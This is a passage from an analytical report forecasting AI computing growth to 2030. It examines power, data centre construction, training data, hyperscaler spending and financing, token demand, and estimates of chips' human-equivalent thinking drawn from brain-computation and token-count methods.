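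These results depend heavily on how fast efficiency improves. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI measured a gain of only 1.28× a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate the 2030 figure for 2× growth rises from 179 to 255 GW. Slower growth in the stock also leaves more old chips in use, which makes the 2× figures a little low. Data centres now under construction support the faster gain. Meta's planned Hyperion site in the US works out at about 0.53 kilowatts per H100e in early 2028, assuming cooling and other overheads add a fifth.

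Power use gives a second estimate of wafer needs. By upcurious's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin-generation computing takes about 55,000 leading-edge wafers. The 2× projection adds about 26 GW during 2028, which would take 1.4 million wafers, compared with the 1.0 million calculated earlier.

Forecasts of data centre power often include facilities that run websites, company software and cloud storage. At the end of 2023, AI accounted for about 3 GW of the roughly 40 GW of data centre capacity in North America. Comparing capacity with average use is another common mistake, because data centres of all kinds draw perhaps 40–60% of their rated capacity on average. At 50%, a 179 GW fleet would use about 780 terawatt-hours a year, or 3% of the world electricity demand that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes for 2030. The 904 GW fleet would use about 15%.

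### The grid and ways round it

Connecting a power station to the grid can take longer than building it. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, but transmission lines in the US typically take about ten. At the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study, new US power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a new transformer could take two years to arrive. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that US limits on grid capacity and permits are tightening and that political opposition is growing.

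China and the US can absorb AI's demand for power more easily than Japan, France or the UK. The 30 GW of power capacity that AI had at the end of 2025 would be about 25% of all generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Within the US, companies are choosing places like Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

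A developer can avoid some of the delays by generating electricity on site. Amazon bought a campus in Pennsylvania beside a 2.5 GW nuclear plant, with a contract for up to 960 megawatts (MW). Two utilities objected that Amazon would not pay its fair share of grid costs under the arrangement, and tried to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying. Few existing plants have that much power to spare, so larger sites need new generation, such as gas turbines or off-grid solar panels with batteries.

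Developers can afford to build gas plants to power their chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt they use. A company that already pays for the chips would gain little by leaving them idle to save on generators. Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030 because, for a given amount of computing, chip prices fall faster than power use.

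The makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear may be less willing to expand. Dwarkesh points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that their factories take decades to pay for themselves, so at normal profit margins a new one makes sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Developers could offer higher prices or long contracts, but new factories would still take time to build.

### Building the sites

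Epoch AI estimates that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, measured from the first visible land clearing or construction to the date when the whole campus can draw 1 GW. It uses permits, satellite images and company statements to measure this. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Large sites open in stages, so part of a campus can run AI models while builders work on the rest.

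SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the most computing power of any known site, at 1.5 million H100e, but it ranks second by electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives it 946 MW for computing equipment, compared with 1,037 MW for the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, but Colossus 2 has newer and more efficient chips. The planned sites also rank differently on the two measures. Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, while Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

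According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The sites already under construction would raise that maximum from 1.5 million H100e now to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling only about every eleven months. Growth would therefore slow unless someone builds a larger site unusually fast.

Announced dates can move earlier or later. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which was nearly right. It also forecast that Fairwater would be complete by September 2027, at least seven months earlier than the current completion date. Hyperion's date has moved earlier, since Epoch AI had previously expected it in late 2029 or 2030.

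For the stock to grow 2× in 2028, companies would have to add the equivalent of about 22 Hyperions that year, or about 65 at 3×. The five largest planned sites will together have 9.1 GW for computing equipment when complete, or 11 to 13 GW including cooling. Reaching 87 GW in 2028 therefore also requires many smaller sites, or large ones that outsiders haven't yet found.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

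Epoch AI bases its argument that compute growth will slow on the following estimates of lead time, the delay between planning an expansion and using it.

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
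| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The observed 2.1 years for a gigawatt site fits this table. A constant lead time doesn't reduce the growth rate, and neither does a constant lag between selling chips and running them. Growth slows only while the lead time is getting longer. At 2.5× a year, growing tenfold takes 2.5 years. If each tenfold step took a year longer than that, growth would fall to about 1.9× a year.

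Epoch AI forecast a larger slowdown for OpenAI because delays in its projection accumulate from one step to the next. This makes sense if each step has to wait for the returns on the last, but builders can start several sites at once, construct a campus's buildings in parallel and apply for permits before the money is in place. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch AI accepted that such measures could weaken the effect, perhaps to four extra months per tenfold step, which would leave growth at about 2.2×.

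Separate sites can also share one training run. Each site processes part of a batch of text, and the sites then exchange their proposed changes to the model before the next batch. Epoch AI calculated in a 2024 study that the speed of light would delay each exchange by 0.11 seconds around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. At that rate, 300 days would allow 240 million exchanges, enough for a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

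The amount of data in each exchange is a tighter limit. Sending the changes for a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single current network switch would take about five seconds, which would limit a training run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install more switches and fibre, which should allow runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, according to the study. Epoch AI has since described how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Inference needs much less coordination between sites, because different sites can answer different requests. A shortage of very large sites would therefore affect the largest training runs more than the total amount of machine thinking.

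### Two forecasts for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030, which would produce a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
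| Chips available for the run | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer system | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit arises because a model's layers have to run in sequence, and processing more text at once stops helping beyond a certain point. The study concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chip production.

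It calculated the power for such a run from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips would cut the power needed fourfold, 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Together these savings would reduce the power by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of Llama 3.1, or 6 GW.

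The supply of chips and power has grown faster than the study assumed. The study estimated that the training run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and that one developer might get a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. On the current trend, that many will be running by the end of 2027. The study's central estimate for US AI power capacity in 2030 was 30 GW. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in May 2025 that the US had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. If the same share applies to power, the US will have about 32 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2026.

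So far, chip production has been a tighter limit than power, though the study expected the reverse for 2030. The study identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main obstacles to making more chips, and both later ran short. Power could still become the tighter limit. The largest site's power would need to double about every two years to reach 5 GW, the top of the study's range for a single site, by the end of 2030. It has recently doubled every ten months.

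The 2025 study *AI in 2030* projected that the largest training runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP and need about 10 GW. It found no physical limit that would clearly stop growth before 2030 and identified investment as the main uncertainty. It forecast that installed computing power would grow 2.3× a year, a little below the 2.6× growth in the year to mid-2026. It also forecast that AI's total power demand would grow between 1.5× and 2× a year. If computing power grows 2.5× a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, power demand grows about 1.8× a year, which is within that range.

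Both studies examined what developers could do, and their forecasts of run size cannot yet be confirmed. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run would need to grow about 3.5× a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, or 3× a year to reach 10²⁹. Both rates are slower than the trend of 5× a year since 2020.

### Training data

Text could limit the size of a run even if chips and power were plentiful. The 2024 study estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion distinct tokens, over 30 times as many as the largest training set known at the time. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so this run would use about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what the study's projected run would need.

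Images and video might provide as much training data as text does, though nobody knows how far they improve a model's reasoning. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI thought developers could use up public human-written text before 2030, but that data as a whole would not run out, because models can generate more. It gave the example of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which generated trillions of tokens in training from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers. Generating data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. The 2024 study estimated that generating good enough text for a whole training run might double the computing it needs, which would set a developer back by about six months if computing grows 4× a year.

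## Money and demand as limits

Somebody has to pay for the chips, power stations and data centres that further growth would need. The computing power that buyers add in a year equals the money they spend multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without that adjustment, the gain is 45%. The table uses 1.45× because companies report their spending in dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation. The spending figures are for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers.

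| Growth in spending per year | Where the rate comes from | Growth in new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Spending stays flat | 1.45× |
| 23% | Growth of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 1.8× |
| 70% | Their capital spending since 2023 | 2.5× |
| 118% | Their capital spending in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 3.2× |
| 176% | The rate needed for 4× | 4× |

The 70% row gives the same 2.5× that Epoch AI measures from chip sales. The 118% row is a less reliable guide to chip growth because it compares only two quarters and because companies often pay for land and buildings long before the chips arrive.

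Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. By Epoch AI's measure, it rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. That measure includes the newest Blackwell chips' extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which an H100e rating excludes. In H100e per dollar, the gain from 2023 to 2025 was closer to 40% a year.

### What the largest buyers spend

Hyperscalers' capital spending, or capex, came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The trend pointed to $770 billion in 2026. Spending in the first quarter was $156.1 billion, just above the February projection of $155.1 billion given in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

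Spending then sped up. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) puts it at $230 billion in the third quarter, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Forecasts had been too low for most of the year. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 climbed from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

The five companies' capital spending was 1.33% of US economic output in 2025 and 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. Understanding AI finds no precedent in 20th-century American infrastructure and suggests the railway boom after the Civil War as the nearest comparison. But some of the money goes abroad, and some pays for things other than AI. Epoch AI's figure for computing infrastructure alone rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US output by the first quarter of 2026.

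AI is also taking a larger share of corporate investment. S&P Global (2026) reports that the five companies' share of capital spending in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025. Analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028.

### What a training run costs

Final training runs take a small part of this money, so their cost can grow faster than total spending for a while. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the training cost of 41 frontier models released by the end of 2023. A run doesn't use up its chips, so the estimates counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. On this basis, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, although the hardware would have cost $800 million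 to buy.

Costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (2.0× to 2.9×). Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5× a year. At 2.4× a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. That fits the identity, because 3.5× more money and 1.45× more performance per dollar give 5.1× more compute, close to the measured 5×. The best recent cost estimate fits the older rate better. Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5 was $390 million at rental prices, or perhaps $195 million by the method of Cottier and colleagues. The lower figure implies that costs grew about 2.2× a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but the estimate's range is wide enough to allow 3.5× as well.

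### What fourfold growth would cost

Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, they can keep up their recent growth of about 4× a year only if the world's stock also grows 4× a year. New capacity would then have to grow 4× a year, and spending would have to grow 2.76× a year.

The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI does. That is about 3% of US output and a little under 1% of world output. The percentages assume that output stays at roughly $33 trillion in the US and $115 trillion worldwide.

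| Year | Spending for 2.5× growth | Share of world output | Spending for 4× growth | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | $1.0 trillion | 3% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 1.5% | $2.8 trillion | 8% | 2.4% |
| 2029 | $3.0 trillion | 2.6% | $7.6 trillion | 23% | 6.6% |
| 2030 | $5.1 trillion | 4.5% | $21 trillion | 64% | 18% |

A year later, 4× growth would take half of everything the world produces. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this pace is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Epoch AI assumed that chips improve by about 30% a year, an older figure that would require spending to triple every year. The newer figure delays the problem by only a few months.

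The table slightly understates the cost of switching to 4× growth. If the stock grew 2.6× last year, companies would have to add almost five times as much capacity this year to make it grow 4×, and spend about 3.4 times as much in that first year.

The 2.5× trend would also be expensive, taking 4.5% of world output in 2030, about five times the share in 2027. The construction figures from the previous section suggest even higher spending. At 2.5× a year, AI would need about 97 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 and 2028 together. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so the new capacity would cost about $1.8 trillion a year, compared with an average of about $1.4 trillion in the table.

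The stock would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose total sales reach 125 million H100e by the end of 2027, as the trend implies, and spending then stays flat. Better chips alone would make the stock grow about 1.9× in 2028, 1.7× in 2029 and 1.6× in 2030. By the end of 2030 it would reach roughly 620 million H100e, five times the 2027 figure but less than a third of what 2.5× annual growth would give.

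### Revenue and the demand for tokens

The strongest evidence that spending will keep rising is what customers already pay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.

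Understanding AI cites an estimate that the AI industry's annualised revenue was $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. Hyperscaler capex was running at $920 billion a year, about 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue therefore rose from about 19% of capex to 37% over the year. Revenue still has to cover electricity and salaries as well as chips, but it has been growing faster than capex.

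How long revenue can keep growing this fast depends on what is driving it. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and then threefold in 2024, and You and Bye compare the boom in coding agents with that period. Growth should slow in the same way if customers are mostly catching up with what existing models can do, but it could last longer if each better model opens new uses. At threefold growth a year, the two companies' revenue would match the present world economy in about six years, so growth must slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

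Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand for tokens with supply. It calculates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, and its memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer.

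Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to match 111 measured runs of a model with the same design. Real systems achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are more typical of long agent sessions. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has grown about 10× a year.

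Faster growth in demand than in supply doesn't by itself show that a shortage is close. All providers together were processing around 5 billion tokens a second, most of them in prompts. If models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they were writing about 560 million a second, less than 3% of the 20 billion the Blackwell chips could supply. With demand growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would need more than three years to catch up. Many of the tokens also came from small, cheap models, and price cuts encouraged some of the growth.

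Epoch AI bases its case for a nearer shortage on software engineers' use of AI. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could generate with the longest prompts. Epoch AI's later figure for growth in agentic capacity, 4.6×, is closer to the growth in demand but still less than half of it.

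Prices and service limits are better evidence that computing power was already scarce. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Scarcity encourages companies to buy more chips, but higher prices mean each dollar buys less computing power.

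### Borrowing against future revenue

AI developers can't pay for this expansion from current profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studies how Anthropic financed a $50 billion programme announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, almost all of it owed by other companies.

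The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
2. It buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then makes up any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

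Investors lent the other $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest, without Broadcom's protection. The largest protected part of the debt pays 5.75%. The guarantee is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

Five data centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way. The developers build the sites and rent them to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

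Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. The companies behind the TPU deal plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by the end of 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Lenders accepted the risk when Anthropic was small, but most of them wanted a larger company's guarantee, and the supply of such guarantees depends on the financial health of a few suppliers.

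### Where the money could run short

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Epoch AI found that operating cash flow was growing 23% a year while capital expenditure (capex) grew 70%, and projected that capex would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. By that quarter, capex exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI had projected from trends that this would happen in early 2027 at Google and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta.

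All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, but they need cash now. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier. FactSet (2026) describes a general shift among hyperscalers towards debt, new shares and large leases.

If capex and operating cash flow met at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and both trends continued, the companies would need about $110 billion a quarter in outside funding a year later and about $320 billion a quarter after two years. If lenders refused to provide it and capex could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, new capacity would grow 1.8× a year.

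The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, the Bank said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's TPU deal is circular in that Broadcom guarantees the debt that pays for its own products. Google guarantees rent for Anthropic's data centres while Google's own capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow. A fall in demand for AI could therefore hurt borrowers and guarantors at the same time.

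Investors have also become more cautious. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but got $11 billion. S&P Global describes an investment cycle in which companies cut back for a time once the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it.

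Revenue growth has slowed as well. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after about 144% in the second, according to Fortune. If it kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's spending on compute. OpenAI's revenue gives more reason to doubt that rapid growth will continue. Fortune reported in December that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

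Among 85,000 customers of the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely grown since July, and the share paying for OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. However, Anthropic's customers from the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. Future growth therefore depends more on existing customers using AI for more work and less on new customers.

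Political opposition could slow construction even if money is available. Many candidates in the November 2026 elections campaigned against data centres, and the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, will probably put AI regulation near the top of their agenda in January. The US has over 70% of the world's AI computing power. If it added only as much capacity as the year before while additions elsewhere grew 2.5×, the capacity added worldwide would grow only about 1.45×. This is an extreme case, since developers can move between states or build abroad.

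### When AI output pays for more chips

Could AI raise economic output quickly enough to pay for faster growth in computing? Epoch AI built an economic model to explore this, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The model runs in a loop:

1. The economy invests part of its output in chips, factories, data centres and research.
2. This increases the supply of "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for software efficiency.
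3. More training compute lets AI do more kinds of task. More inference compute mainly lets it do more of each.
4. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

A unit of effective compute costs 1 / (H × S), where H is the computation a dollar buys and S is the software efficiency. Research improves both. For hardware, the model uses

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

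where I is research spending and θ sets how productive that spending is. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. The same equation, with its own values, applies to software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only when somebody buys new chips.

*GATE*'s main result is that the loop can make economic growth accelerate, but several bottlenecks can weaken it. Tasks that AI can't do hold back output if the economy needs them alongside the automated ones. Hardware and software also approach physical limits. The faster the economy expands its stock of chips, the more each additional chip costs. The spending identity omits this last effect by assuming that a dollar buys 45% more each year however fast spending grows.

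*GATE*'s most important assumption is that a benevolent planner who foresees the future chooses all investment to maximise the present value of people's consumption. The model therefore estimates how much investment would be worthwhile, which may be far more than actual lenders would provide. Users can add uncertainty about AI progress, which tends to reduce investment. *GATE* also assumes a fixed list of tasks and leaves out shortages of training data. In the model, displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the workforce.

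A smaller version of this loop already operates inside the AI companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, about half its annualised revenue of $81 billion in October. That can continue while customers move money to AI from other things. But if the whole world's AI computing grew 4× a year, it would soon need more money than customers could move, so total economic output would have to rise. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. However, that growth came from building the infrastructure, whereas the loop in *GATE* depends on what AI produces once the infrastructure is running.

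## Converting chips into human-equivalent thinking

To convert a chip count into human-equivalent thinking, a forecaster must estimate how many workers each chip is equivalent to and decide which people to count. Central estimates of workers per chip differ by a factor of more than 200, and the choice of people can change the result by another factor of 20 or more.

### Whose thinking to count

The broadest human baseline is all the thinking people do while awake, including daydreaming and everyday planning. Paid work is a smaller baseline, and knowledge work, which people do mainly with information, is smaller still. The number of researchers is a sufficient baseline for judging whether AI could speed up its own development.

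| Human baseline | People | Hours a week each | Total hours a week | Nonstop AI workers needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waking thought | 8.1 billion | 112 | 910 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Paid work | 3.5 billion | 40 | 140 billion | 830 million |
| Knowledge work | 1 billion | 40 | 40 billion | 240 million |
| Research | 10 million | 40 | 400 million | 2.4 million |
| Work at frontier AI labs | 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 | 2,400 |

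These headcounts are round numbers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives the figure of 1 billion knowledge workers, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

A week has 168 hours, so an AI that runs nonstop at human speed works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. The last column adjusts for this. Several published estimates compare AIs running nonstop with a headcount of employees, which understates the AIs' work by a factor of 4.2.

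In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) compare AI with the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, a tenth of the world figure. Counting all waking thought instead of only knowledge work raises the target 23-fold, which adds 3.4 years at 2.5× growth a year.

### Dividing chip speed by brain speed

The oldest way to convert chips into human equivalents is to divide the speed of the chips by the speed of a brain. Most recent versions use a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and summarised the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

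Carlsmith put most weight on counting signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches its synapses and influences the neurons on the other side. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In a simple model, calculating the effect of one arrival takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated:

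10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The brain also needs computation to determine whether each neuron fires. Models of this process take between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons gives the same total range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within that range too. The brain has other kinds of signals, such as slower chemical ones, but Carlsmith's best guess is that they would not add much to the total.

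Other approaches give a wider spread of estimates. One is to estimate the computation needed to replace a small part of the nervous system, then scale it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling this up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons or something else. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more than that. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the main range is too low, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

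The brain's energy use puts an upper limit on how much computation it can do. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at room temperature one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

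Carlsmith concluded that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the brain on any task, given suitable software, which could be very hard to find. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, although a better design might need fewer. Carlsmith also doubts that it makes sense to ask for a brain's exact "FLOP/s equivalent", just as it makes little sense to ask for a steel bridge's exact equivalent in bricks.

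The table converts the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 into human-equivalent thinking. Carlsmith gives his figure without specifying how many bits each number needs, so the table shows results for both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic at the chips' peak dense speed. The last column uses 12% of the 8-bit peak, roughly what Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies for chips running models.

| FLOP/s per brain | Brains, 8-bit peak | Brains, 16-bit peak | Brains, 8-bit at 12% utilisation |
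|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 billion | 380 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 16 million | 3.8 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | 160,000 | 38,000 |

A brain simulation might run short of memory long before arithmetic capacity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, the combined memory of 12,500 H100s. If each simulation needed its own 12,500 chips, 16 million H100s could simulate only about 1,300 brains. Language models avoid this problem because they are smaller and many conversations can share one copy of a model's parameters.

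Sharma estimates the world's AI computing speed from data centre electricity instead of chip sales, and gets 1.8 to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 2024. The 6.9 million H100e sold by the end of that year had a combined 16-bit peak of 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so the two approaches roughly agree. Sharma assumes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, ten times Carlsmith's figure, so the estimate is equivalent to 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. Sharma calls the brain unit a rough yardstick and says it is not a claim about minds.

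### Counting tokens and tasks at OpenAI

Forecasters can also compare what models produce with what people produce, without reference to the brain. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used two methods to make this comparison for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. Both methods start from the number of tokens GPT-5 generates in a day.

They estimated this number from OpenAI's chips and checked it against usage:

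1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, of which about 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users.
2. At 5–30% utilisation, these chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. This assumes 4-bit arithmetic on chips that support it and 8-bit on the others.
3. GPT-5 probably has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
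4. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and developers using GPT-5 in their own software would add perhaps a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch AI combined the two approaches, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible.

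For the token method, Epoch AI assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute. An eight-hour day then contains about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. For some work it's worth more. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the job. On harder problems, GPT-5 may write many pages of reasoning to reach an answer that an expert finds quickly.

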